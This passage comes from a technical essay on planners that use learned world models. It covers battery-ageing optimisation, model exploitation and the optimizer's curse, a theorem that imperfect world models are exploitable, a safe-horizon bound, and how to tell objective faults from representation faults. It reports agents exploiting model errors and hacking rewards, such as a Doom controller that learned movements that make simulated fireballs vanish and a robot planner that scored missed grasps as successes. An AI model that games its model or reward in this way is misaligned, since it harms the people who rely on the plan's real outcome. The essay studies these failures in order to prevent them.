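The simple ageing cost came with narrower charge limits, so the drop from 14.4% to 2.5% reflects both changes. The comparison between 14.4% and 1.7% better isolates the effect of counting ageing, because both plans could use the full voltage range and the researchers had already found that maximising revenue alone gave very similar outcomes with either battery model. Most of that gap is therefore probably due to leaving ageing out of the objective.

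A better model of ageing both increased revenue and reduced capacity loss. The plan with the physical model earned 17% more than the plan with the simple ageing cost and lost 30% less capacity. The simple plan was evidently not at the physical limit, where earning more would mean losing more capacity. Its cells lost as much capacity per full cycle as cells run for revenue alone, so it protected them mainly by using them less.

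This is partial evidence for the argument about learned representations. It shows on real hardware that an optimiser can use up a physical quantity because its objective leaves that quantity out. But the optimiser was conventional, used a battery model that engineers had written by hand, and was given all the prices in advance. The experiment was done in a laboratory on single cells, with only two for each plan, although the two cells gave almost identical results in each of the ageing-aware plans. The revenue-only plan's model also overestimated revenue because it did not account for the cells' voltage limits. It forecast €0.194, about two-thirds more than the cells earned.

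In a newer study, *Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage*, Xia, Schiele and colleagues (2026) find a similar cost in a more complicated market, though only in simulation. They use real British market data to model a battery that trades electricity and also sells services that keep the grid's frequency stable. Taking ageing into account raised revenue over the battery's lifetime by up to 32%, and a more detailed model of ageing added up to 16% more. Eight of the eleven earlier studies they compare omit some or all ageing: three leave it out entirely, and five count wear from use but not the ageing that happens while a battery sits idle.

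How much battery wear is worth accepting depends on how the owner values the future. In Xia and colleagues' simulations, low discount rates favoured plans that balanced the two types of ageing, while high discount rates favoured working the battery hard. An owner who needs the money soon may be right to wear the battery out early, provided the plan includes the cost of that wear.

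## How planners act on false predictions

The revenue-only battery plan earned less than its model had forecast. The model overestimated the profit from some trades, and a planner searching for profit tends to select such trades. This is *model exploitation*, in which the planner selects a plan because the world model wrongly predicts that it will do well.

### Why the chosen plan is usually overrated

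Suppose a planner compares five plans, each of which would really earn a return of 10. The world model's estimates are 9.1, 10.4, 9.8, 11.3 and 9.4. These average 10, so they are not too high overall. But the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, 11.3, which then earns 1.3 less than predicted.

More generally, the predicted return of plan $i$ is its true return plus an error:

$$\hat{J}_i = J_i + e_i.$$

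Picking the largest $\hat{J}_i$ favours plans with a high true return and also plans with a high error. If the plans are equally good, the choice depends only on error. If the errors are also independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the highest estimate is too high by 1.5 on average among 10 plans, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. In practice, similar plans tend to share errors, so comparing 1,000 similar plans inflates the estimate less than comparing 1,000 plans with independent errors. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the "optimizer's curse" in 2006. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) cites their work when it warns that planners exploit inaccurate models.

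So far the planner has lost nothing, because all the plans were worth the same. It loses when the worse plans also have larger prediction errors. Suppose it compares equal numbers of familiar plans, which resemble the training data, and unfamiliar ones. The familiar plans are worth 10, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The unfamiliar plans are worth only 8, but their errors have a standard deviation of 3.

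| Plans of each kind | Average predicted return of the chosen plan | Average true return of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 15.5 | 8.0 |

When the planner searches more plans, the one it picks has a higher predicted score but a worse actual outcome. It picks the unfamiliar plan about a quarter of the time when choosing between one familiar and one unfamiliar plan, and an unfamiliar plan about 85% of the time when choosing among ten of each. This depends on the unfamiliar plans having larger prediction errors. If their errors were also only 0.5, the planner would nearly always pick a familiar plan, and a wider search would do no harm.

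### A controller trained inside its own model

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration with a task from the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The reward is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, which is about a minute of play. An average above 750 over 100 runs counts as solving the task.

The researchers recorded 10,000 runs of random play and trained an encoder to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They then trained a world model to predict the next latent state and whether the player would die. They used an evolutionary search to find a controller that survived for as long as possible inside the world model, without playing the real game. Training inside a model is attractive partly because a learned model can run faster than many conventional simulators (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026).

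In some runs of the first experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all. In others, its movements made a fireball vanish as it began to form, which no movement does in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the world model is often wrong about situations far from its training data. The controller also received the world model's internal memory as input, which made it easier for the search to find movements that manipulated that memory.

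The researchers made their world model harder to exploit by adding randomness. The model gives a probability distribution over the next latent state, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the simulation samples from it. The simulated game is almost deterministic at low temperatures, while at high temperatures its fireballs move less predictably than in the real game. The researchers trained a controller at each of five temperatures and averaged each one's score over 100 runs of the real game.

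| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

For comparison, random play scored 210 and the best entry on a public leaderboard scored 820. The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures were almost perfect inside the model but no better than random play in the real game.

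Model exploitation explains only part of that gap. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters did not fire, regardless of what the controller did, so almost any controller would have scored close to the maximum. The model was wrong about every plan, so the search had no particular error to find. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because only certain movements made them vanish.

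At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model, so the model's score was no longer inflated. Higher temperatures added so much randomness that the simulated game became too hard to learn from. The researchers could identify the best temperature only because they could test every controller in the real game. A developer who trains inside a model because real trials are dangerous would find it harder to choose a temperature.

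The world model also failed to track the number of monsters. This may have contributed to its wrong predictions about fireballs, in which case an incomplete latent state led to false predictions, but the experiment did not test this.

### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a theoretical paper from May 2026, defines exploitation by how a model ranks policies, not by how large its errors are. The real transitions $T$ and the world model's $\hat{T}$ are *exploitable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

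$$J_{T}(\pi) > J_{T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{T}}(\pi).$$

So $\pi'$ is better than $\pi$ in the model but worse in reality. The definition depends on which policies are available and on the reward, which is the same in the model and in reality. It closely follows an earlier definition of reward hacking, and the paper proves that any case of exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking.

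Under this definition, a model can be inaccurate without being exploitable. In one of the paper's examples, the world has three states, and the model mixes the real transition probabilities with 30% pure chance. Its predictions are wrong, but it still ranks a family of policies in the correct order.

Such cases are exceptional, according to the main theorem. It applies when the set of available policies contains an *open subset*, which includes a policy and every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities. The model and reality are then exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

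The proof compares the gradients of the predicted and true returns. A return's gradient is the direction of policy adjustment that raises it fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small adjustment raises the predicted return and lowers the true one. A small step that way and another the opposite way give two policies that the two returns rank in opposite orders. Otherwise, the gradients point the same way at every policy in the open subset. Because each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies, and the predicted and true returns must rank them identically.

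The theorem still applies when the planner is restricted to the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small the margin, or to the set of all nearly deterministic policies. It does not apply to some short lists of policies. For example, the paper describes three policies whose ranking is the same under every possible transition model, because one earns the reward at every step and another never does. However, the paper gives no general condition under which a finite list is safe.

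"Exploitable" means only that a reversed pair exists. A planner might never find it, and the pair might be two mediocre policies that no search would select. The reversal can also be small. Two of the paper's examples have reversals of 0.3 and 2, where the highest possible return is 10. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals probably matter little for safety. Since almost every learned model is exploitable in this sense, the size of the reversals is more informative than their existence.

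### The safe horizon

The paper's second main result limits that size. It counts a reversal only if the real difference between the two policies and the predicted difference both exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model's error, $\delta$, is the largest gap between the real and the predicted probability of any outcome, over all states and actions. The *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that count. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ exists, whatever the available policies, if the effective horizon is no longer than the *safe horizon*:

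$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} + \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2} + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, this simplifies to

$$H(1,\delta) = 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}.$$

A maximum error of 0.01 therefore allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. A horizon ten times longer requires an error about a hundred times smaller. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, which would require an error below roughly 0.000009.

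The formula comes from a bound on how far a policy's predicted return can be from its true return. With an effective horizon of $h$, the difference is at most

$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}.$$

A reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ requires the model's errors on the two policies to total more than $2\varepsilon$. They total at most $2B$, so no such reversal exists when $B \le \varepsilon$. With $h = 11$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $B$ is exactly 1.

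A simple example from the paper reaches this bound. A machine earns a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks permanently, and nothing after that. Action A is safe, but action B breaks the machine with probability $\delta$ each time it is taken. The world model swaps the effects of the two actions.

With $\delta = 0.01$ and an effective horizon of 11, always choosing A earns a true return of 11 and always choosing B earns 10. The model predicts that B earns more, so the planner chooses B and loses 1. With the same error and an effective horizon of 101, the true returns are 101 for A and 50.5 for B. The planner still chooses B and loses half of the available return.

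The safe horizon depends heavily on how the designer sets the tolerance. A reversal of 1 is 9% of the highest possible return over 11 steps but 1% over 101. If the designer instead tolerates reversals of up to 10% of the highest possible return, the same bound allows about 12 steps with an error of 0.01 and about 1,100 with an error of 0.0001.

The planner's real loss can also exceed $\varepsilon$, because the planner chooses the worse policy even if the model predicts only a tiny advantage for it. The definition doesn't count such a case as a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$. Within the safe horizon, the bound on prediction error still limits the loss to $2\varepsilon$.

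The formula is more useful for showing how model error and horizon trade off than for certifying a robot, because it is hard to apply to a real latent planner. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, whereas latent states are usually continuous. The error $\delta$ is a worst case, so one badly predicted situation raises it even if the planner never encounters that situation. Many latent world models predict a single next state instead of a distribution. If that state is even slightly wrong, the model assigns probability 1 to something that does not happen, so $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ is only two steps.

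### Missed grasps that carried the cube

Sommer and Schilling found a clear recent case of exploitation in a simulated robot task. Using only camera images, an arm must pick up a cube and move it to a target position. Their planner, RP1, is a small neural network that revises a plan eight times before the arm moves. They trained it with a fixed world model to reduce the predicted number of steps to the goal.

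In the failed runs with LeWorldModel, the model made false predictions about contact. In some plans, the gripper missed the cube, but the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. Such a plan scores well in the model, and improving the search cannot correct that score.

This happened even though RP1 limits every action to within 2.5 standard deviations of the demonstrated ones to keep its plans close to the training data. RP1 also evaluates only nine imagined futures per decision, compared with 9,000 for the best conventional planner in the test. Comparing few futures at run time therefore doesn't protect a planner if training has already searched for whatever the model scores highly.

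To correct the world model, Sommer and Schilling ran the planner in the simulator and recorded what actually happened. They trained the model further on an equal mix of these recordings and the original demonstrations, then retrained the planner. They did the same with a second world model, PLDM. Doing nothing succeeds in 56% of these tasks, so they also report a rescaled score on which doing nothing scores 0 and succeeding every time scores 100.

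| World model | Success before | Success after | Rescaled score before | Rescaled score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

The rise from 66.6 to 84.8 doesn't measure how much harm the missed-grasp error did. The researchers observed that error with LeWorldModel, where success rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Retraining also gives the model more data on the situations its planner visits, which could reduce other errors.

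A second round of retraining improved PLDM but not LeWorldModel. On a separate set of tasks used to choose between versions, PLDM's score rose from 83.3% after one round to 90.3% after two, while LeWorldModel's went from 93.0% to 92.8%. The table shows the better round for each model. Sommer and Schilling report that the missed-grasp errors became much less common, but they do not claim to have eliminated exploitation. A retrained model will still have some errors, and the retrained planner may exploit them.

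Recording failures in a simulator does little harm, but on a physical machine, the failures needed to correct the model could be the damage the designers wanted to avoid.

A planner can also fail because of how it scores plans, even if its predictions are sound. In a navigation task with a wall between two rooms, Sommer and Schilling changed the scoring method but kept the same world model and conventional search. The planner reached distant goals in 13.3% of runs when it scored plans by distance between latent states, and in 73.0% when it used a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining. A point just beyond the wall may be close in latent space even though it takes many steps to reach.

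### A small gap on one task

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) looked for exploitation and found little sign of it. Their planner starts with five action sequences from a trained policy. It adjusts each one slightly in the direction that the world model predicts will raise the return, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and replans.

Spieler and Behnke ran the test with a Dreamer world model that predicted 15 steps ahead on Acrobot Swingup, a task where a simulated two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the average difference between predicted and actual return was small. They suggest that the short horizon probably limited exploitation of the model's errors and that replanning at every step may have compensated for them. A penalty for uncertain predictions can't explain the small difference, because this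 version of the planner didn't have one.

With only five candidates and one adjustment each, the planner in this test had few opportunities to find a favourable error. The task was also hard, and the planner averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000, though no other method in the comparison did better. The small gap therefore shows mainly that the model correctly predicted low returns. Spieler and Behnke caution that models for other tasks may be less accurate.

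With a different world model, however, they found that looking further ahead or optimising for more iterations sometimes made performance worse. They suggest that the model may be inaccurate, especially beyond the horizon used in its training. In a task with a simulated running dog, an existing planner called TD-MPC2 overestimated the value of its situation early in training and underestimated it by the end.

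Underestimates may go unnoticed because the planner avoids the plans they affect. When a prediction is too high, the planner tries the plan and the outcome can reveal the error. Spieler and Behnke found underestimates when they gave one version of TD-MPC2 a set of runs by a much better policy, and it predicted nearly the same low value for all of them. The camera-only wax model made the same kind of error when it predicted that a safe lift of the pan would end in failure.

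The difference between the missed grasps and the small gap on Acrobot may come from how often the planners received new observations. RP1 carried out 25 simulator actions before taking a new observation, whereas Dream-MPC replanned after every action. The difference between the tasks may also matter. A gripper slightly out of position may miss the cube completely, while a small error in predicting a pendulum's motion usually stays small for a few steps. Neither paper tests these explanations against each other.

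Replanning can correct only errors that show up in the observations. If a robot fails to grasp a cube, the next image shows the cube still on the table. But if a motor is overheating out of the camera's view, the next image shows no sign of it, and replanning repeats the same false assumption.

### Damage that the reward does not count

All of these comparisons are about reward. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the real world and the model have the same states and the same reward function. Damage that doesn't affect the reward changes neither the true nor the predicted return, so it can't reverse a ranking.

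In the toy hotplate, reward A ignores heat. Under this reward, all policies that read only the pan's position have the same ranking in reality as in a model where the heat never changes. The model and reality are therefore not exploitable at any horizon, even though the best plan burns the wax.

Under reward B, which penalises the highest heat level, the model ranks two plans in the wrong order for a pan that starts cold. It predicts more reward for leaving the pan on the plate than for lifting it on alternate steps, but lifting it actually earns far more. The damage now counts as model exploitation, although only the reward has changed, not the model or the physics.

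Under either reward, the transition error $\delta$ would reveal the missing heat only if it were measured on the full physical state. It would then be 1, because the model assigns probability 1 to the heat staying constant, whereas measured on position alone it is 0. Under reward A, the predicted and actual returns are equal, so a check like Spieler and Behnke's would find no gap between them.

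## Whether the fault lies in the objective, the predictions or the representation

The toy hotplate's planner burns the wax under both reward A and reward B, but the damage counts as model exploitation only under B. An engineer who wants to prevent the damage could rewrite the reward, retrain the world model or change what the encoder keeps. The right choice depends on where the fault lies, and writers on the subject disagree about that.

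### Three diagnoses

On the *specification view*, the designers gave the system the wrong objective. Dario Amodei and colleagues gave a well-known statement of this view in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), with the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while carrying a box across a room. They argue that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may give no weight to the rest. The drained aquifer and the worn bearing would then be side effects that the designers did not think to mention in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems fit this view because they apply whatever the machine represents.

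In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) describes how her version of the worry changed. About ten years earlier, she feared that a robot told to clean up a room would destroy a house of cards because it did not know that people cared about it. Today's language models do know, but the objective that developers give them does not include that knowledge. Developers also cannot simply ask the model what people want and optimise for the answer, because Dragan finds that rewording a question can reverse the reply.

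The *prediction view* treats the harm as a failure to estimate or forecast the state of the world. It comes naturally to control engineers, who traditionally list the variables that matter and then use a method such as the Kalman filter to estimate each one from noisy readings. Kim and colleagues call such hidden variables "known unknowns", because the system has a place for them and can track its uncertainty. They use the language of state estimation for the hotplate too, but explain that the comparison is limited because a learned latent state may have no variable for temperature, which would make temperature an "unknown unknown".

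That possibility leads to the *representation view*, on which the intended objective cannot be written in the system's terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents whose goals refer to the states or objects in their own model of the world, their *ontology*. If such an agent replaces its ontology, the old goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. John Wentworth's "pointers problem" (2020) concerns a similar gap between people and machines. People value things as those things appear in their own models of the world, and a machine's model may contain nothing that corresponds to them.

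*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a general reason to expect such gaps. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot model every detail accurately. Mootz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their two-variable system, where the gap "can only be closed by changing what the encoder keeps".

### Which repair would be enough

These views recommend different repairs, so one way to compare them is to change one part of the system, leave the rest alone and see whether the harm stops. Four repairs are available:

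- *Better predictions* correct the world model's forecasts.
- A *rewritten objective* changes the function that the planner maximises.
- A *richer latent state* keeps more of what the sensors already record.
- A *new sensor* records something that no existing sensor does.

In the table, a repair is necessary if the harm continues without it even when the engineers make all the other repairs, and enough if it stops the harm by itself. Each row covers a case in which the machine still has to do its job, which rules out switching it off, and has only the faults named in that row.

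| Case | Better predictions | Rewritten objective | Richer latent state | New sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model mispredicts a quantity it represents | Necessary and enough | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The quantity is represented but not in the objective | Not needed | Necessary and enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| The quantity is in the sensor data but not in the latent state | Necessary for the added quantity, not enough | Necessary, not enough | Necessary, not enough | Not needed |
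| The quantity is in no sensor | Necessary for the added quantity, not enough | Necessary, not enough | Necessary, not enough | Necessary, not enough |
| The quantity is omitted but later affects represented ones | Necessary if the objective stays the same; enough if the effect on the score is early and large | Necessary if that effect is too late or too small | Usually necessary for accurate long-range predictions | Necessary if past observations do not reveal the quantity |

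The missed grasps in Sommer and Schilling's experiment belong in the first row because the predictions were at fault. The objective was right, and the latent state held enough information about the cube that retraining on real outcomes made the false predictions much rarer.

The grid batteries that Reniers and colleagues tested are an example of the case in the second row, because a more detailed battery model made little difference until the objective included the cost of wear.

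In the third row, a richer latent state is necessary but not sufficient. If engineers add heat to the toy hotplate's latent state but keep reward A, the planner will predict the burnt wax correctly and burn it anyway. The omission is then an ordinary specification error. A new sensor also does not help if the encoder discards its readings. The specification and representation views are therefore compatible in these cases, because engineers have to repair both the objective and the latent state.

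Designers can already enrich a latent state in several ways. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* describes systems that add safety labels to the world model's training loss, so that the planner and the safety filter share a latent state trained to predict safety. Other designs leave the world model unchanged and train a separate encoder on the labels. A classifier on the unchanged latent state is easier to add, but it cannot recover information that the world model's encoder has discarded.

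"Necessary" in the third and fourth rows has an exception. If a hidden quantity stays within a known range, a wide enough safety margin can protect it, with some loss of performance.

### The overheating pan

In the wax experiment, the designers' 72°C limit was sound, but the camera-only controller could not check whether the limit was met because its latent state contained too little information about temperature.

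Lowering the limit to 65°C would not have solved this, because it would have changed the labels without adding any information about heat to the colour images. A rule based on something the camera does show could have prevented the damage. A rule to keep the pan off the plate would be easy to check and would prevent burning, but the wax would never melt. A limit on the time spent on the plate would be a better compromise if the encoder kept track of time and the plate's setting rarely changed. So rewriting the objective can prevent the harm if people accept a worse result at the task.

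Adding infrared input solved the problem under the same rule, so the rule was not the obstacle. However, Kim and colleagues trained a new world model and a new filter for each set of sensors, so the comparison does not isolate the latent state as the cause.

The prediction view also has some support. Using infrared only as a training target improved the model's forecasts and was enough for the controller to lift the pan every time, so the infrared camera was needed in training but not at run time. However, that controller's timing was less consistent, which suggests that better forecasts only partly made up for poor knowledge of the present temperature.

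### Replacing predictions with real outcomes

An experimenter with a simulator can run part of the repair test directly. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, did so with five families of world model on four simulated tasks. They saved the simulator's exact state, ran 300 different action sequences from it and recorded where each one ended. They then scored every sequence twice by its distance from the goal in latent space, once using the latent state that the world model had predicted and once using the latent state computed from the real outcome.

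The second score is what a planner would get from perfect predictions with the same representation and distance measure. If it ranks the sequences much better than the first score does, the predictions were at fault. If it ranks them just as badly, the problem is in the representation or the distance measure. For LeWorldModel, each ranking correlated with the physical ranking as follows, where 1 is perfect agreement.

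| Task | With predicted outcomes | With real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | near 0 | near 0 |

On Reacher, nearly all of the loss came from prediction. On PushT, perfect predictions helped a great deal but left a sizeable error. On Cube, they did not help, and they did not help the other four model families either. *PhyLatent*'s example of a physically worse outcome that ranked closer to the goal was also from a cube task.

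The Cube result has two possible explanations. The latent state may lack the cube's position, or it may contain the position in a form that plain distance barely reflects. Each problem needs a different repair. The test used only 64 starting states per task, and it measured positions and angles, not hidden quantities such as heat.

Which prediction errors are corrected can matter more than how much error is removed. Min and colleagues split the prediction error into a part common to all the action sequences and a part that differs between them. In a larger test with 256 starting states per task, the common part contributed more to the total error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the part that differs led to better choices than correcting only the common part, even though more error remained. A planner compares plans, so an error that shifts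 every prediction in the same direction may have little effect on their ranking. In a separate study with LeWorldModel, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks, so there is no general rule about which to correct first.

In one control experiment, prediction error was misleading. Removing the part of LeWorldModel's loss that keeps its latent states spread out made the representation collapse. Prediction error then fell by four orders of magnitude, because there was hardly anything left to predict, even though the planner's success rate fell on every task.

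Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to an effective repair. Min and colleagues fine-tuned models in 72 runs with six training objectives. Some objectives improved the predicted differences between actions, but the researchers could not confirm that any objective they tested in full planning beat ordinary training of the same length.

### Goals and changing representations

Enriching the latent state can disrupt the objective, because the objective is a function of that state. After engineers retrain an encoder, the same numbers may mean something else, which would make the outputs of a safety classifier trained on the old numbers meaningless. This is a small, practical form of de Blanc's ontological crisis.

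V-JEPA 2-AC largely avoids the problem because its user specifies the goal with a photograph, which a retrained encoder can turn into a new goal latent. However, the goal still covers only what a photograph shows.

Translating an old goal faithfully can also preserve its omissions. The obvious translation of reward A into a latent state that includes heat still gives a reward of 1 whenever the pan is on the plate, at any heat. de Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for carrying goals across a change of ontology. For the hotplate, that procedure would have to go back to what the designers wanted, because the old reward does not depend on heat.

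Engineers also cannot fix the meaning of a variable just by naming it. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics*, an online essay, illustrates this with a thought experiment about diamonds. Designers write a physics simulator by hand and search for an initial state that, together with a rule for reading off observations, reproduces everything the AI system has seen. They hope to find diamonds in the simulated state and write a goal about them. But the simulator can simulate a computer, so the search may find a state in which a simulated computer calculates the observations by some other method. The diamonds would then not be where the designers expect them.

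The thought experiment involves an impossibly large search, so it is weak evidence about neural networks in practice. It does show that a variable labelled "temperature" may not end up storing the temperature. When a quantity can be measured, a direct remedy is to train the variable against the instrument, as Mootz and colleagues did when they trained encoders to keep the cart's position.

The pointers problem is therefore much easier for heat or battery charge than for something like community well-being, which has no agreed instrument. Demski and Garrabrant argue that people value things at the level of tables and chairs, so their values can survive a complete change in the underlying physics. This is a reason for optimism about everyday quantities such as temperature, which engineers could measure usefully long before anyone understood molecules.

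They also explain how a system can predict well and still misunderstand what lies behind its observations. Consider a system that learns by weighing hypotheses according to Bayes' rule. If it gives hypothesis $h$ an initial probability of $\pi(h)$, its total prediction loss, measured in log probability, exceeds that of $h$ by at most

$$\log \frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

This holds even if every hypothesis is false, but in that case the system may estimate hidden variables badly and misjudge what causes what. Accurate forecasts of the observations therefore do not guarantee that the model contains the variable the designers' goal refers to.

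### Rewriting a model error as a reward error

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a case of model exploitation can be redescribed as reward hacking with a suitably constructed second reward, which seems to favour the specification view. Its formal definition of reward hacking mirrors its definition of exploitation. Two rewards are *hackable* if, in the same environment, one ranks policy $\pi$ above $\pi'$ and the other ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$.

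The proof relies on *visit counts*. Let $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ in the real world, with later visits discounted. The true return is then the reward for each state and action multiplied by its visit count, added up:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Suppose that $\pi$ is really better than $\pi'$ and the world model ranks them the other way round. Define a second reward as the difference in their visit counts:

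$$R'(s,a) = F^{\pi'}(s,a) - F^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Under this reward, the advantage of $\pi'$ over $\pi$ is

$$J_{R'}(\pi') - J_{R'}(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\big(F^{\pi'}(s,a) - F^{\pi}(s,a)\big)^2 > 0.$$

The sum of squares is positive because two policies with different true returns cannot have identical visit counts. So $\pi$ has the higher return under $R$ and $\pi'$ has the higher return under $R'$, which makes the two rewards hackable.

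The example of the machine that breaks permanently has such a reward. Action A is safe, action B has a 0.01 probability of breaking the machine each time it is taken, and the effective horizon is 11 steps.

| State and action | Visits if always A | Visits if always B | Second reward $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, A | 11 | 0 | −11 |
| Working, B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Broken, B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under $R'$, always choosing B earns 101 and always choosing A earns −121. The difference is 222, which equals $11^2 + 10^2 + 1^2$.

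The planner had the correct reward from the start and chose B because its world model had swapped the effects of the two actions. An engineer who accepted the redescription and tried to correct the reward would find nothing to change, but she could prevent the breakages by recording what B actually does and retraining the model.

The construction also proves less about world models than it appears to, because it depends only on the two policies having different true returns, not on how the world model ranks them. A reward that reverses the ranking of two unequal policies therefore exists even if the world model is perfect. Calculating that reward also requires the real visit counts, which a faulty world model gets wrong.

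The reverse construction is not always possible. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the intended reward gives 1 for each press of the left button, but the written reward gives 1 for each press of the right. The policies "always left" and "always right" then rank in opposite orders under the two rewards. Changing only the transition model cannot reverse their ranking under the intended reward, because "always left" gets 1 at every step whatever state the machine enters, and "always right" gets nothing. No model error is therefore equivalent to this reward error.

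The two directions differ because a reward can assign any value to any state and action, but a transition model can only change how likely each state is. If neither the reward nor the policies depend on the state, changing the transition model has no effect on the return.

The results also assume that reality and the model share the same finite set of states, and the paper leaves partial observability to future work. The theorem therefore does not cover a latent state that omits heat. To apply the theorem to the toy hotplate, someone first has to decide what the model implies about heat, for example that it never changes.

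### When the damage feeds back

An omitted quantity may affect the objective later, as in the last row of the table. The problem may then look like a pure specification error for years before any prediction fails.

Suppose a coastal farm's aquifer holds 60 units of water and rain adds 4 each year. The planner must permanently choose one of two pump settings. Gentle pumping uses 4 units a year and gives a yearly crop of 4. Full pumping uses 10 and gives a crop of 10, but it empties the aquifer in ten years. Seawater then enters and the farm never produces another crop. The planner's world model has no variable for the water level and predicts that either setting will give the same crop every year for ever.

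For ten years, the system's predictions about the crop are perfect. An inspector during that time would find an accurate model and a reward that does not include water, and would probably blame the reward. The omission becomes an obvious prediction error only in the eleventh year, when the model predicts a crop of 10 and the farm produces nothing because the aquifer is already full of salt.

Whether accurate predictions would have saved the aquifer depends on the discount factor, here applied once a year.

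| Discount factor | Full pumping, predicted return | Full pumping, true return | Gentle pumping, predicted and true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 65 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 96 | 400 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the model wrongly ranks full pumping above gentle pumping. A planner with accurate predictions would choose gentle pumping, so better predictions are enough to protect the aquifer. At 0.9, full pumping scores higher even in reality, so the planner would ruin the aquifer even with accurate predictions, and only a different objective would protect it. The true ranking changes at about 0.95.

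Sometimes an agent can discover its model's error only by taking the harmful action. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents revise their causal models, gives the example of a governor who considers paying a bounty for snakes. In reality, the locals may respond by breeding them. If the governor offers no bounty, he observes the same thing whichever model is true. If he offers one, he observes something he cannot explain with his own model and revises his beliefs, but only after he has introduced the bounty.

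Feedback can also arrive early enough to be useful. As the water level falls, the farm's pumps might use slightly more electricity, and a system that recorded this could infer the level long before the wells ran dry. The weaker this effect is, the noisier the estimate, because Mootz and colleagues' formula for recovering a hidden variable divides by the strength of the variable's effect. Engineers would also have to train the world model to track the water level from its past observations, so better predictions in this case depend on a richer latent state.

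### What the definitions decide

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "objective". The designers in the wax experiment wrote a rule about degrees Celsius that matched what they wanted, but the camera-only controller used a learned function of its latent state that did not. If "written objective" means the function that the system maximises, the burnt wax involves a specification error as well as an omission. But then every harmful plan that scores well on accurate predictions is a specification error, so the label does not help an engineer choose between a new rule and a new sensor.

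The meaning of "prediction error" can expand in the same way. The toy hotplate's model predicts the pan's position without error, but its error on the full physical state is as large as possible. Someone who always measures error on the full state could call every harmful omission a prediction failure.

Assigning the fault to the objective, the predictions or the representation does not change the physical facts. An engineer who calls the burnt wax a specification error still has to give the planner information about temperature or accept a rule that treats every pan as hot.

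## Which safeguards work against which fault

Engineers often have to add a safeguard before they know whether a system's fault lies in its objective, its predictions or its latent state. Many published safeguards reuse the planner's latent state and predictions. These safeguards can help a great deal against false predictions, but they usually miss a quantity that the latent state omits.

### Penalties for uncertain predictions

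In 2020, two research groups each proposed a method to keep a planner out of situations where its world model had little training data. Both train a policy from a fixed set of recordings, so the system cannot correct its model by trying things out.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model may be about the result of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's penalised predicted return never exceeds its true return. Nobody knows the true error, so Yu and colleagues estimate it from the variance that the learned model predicts.

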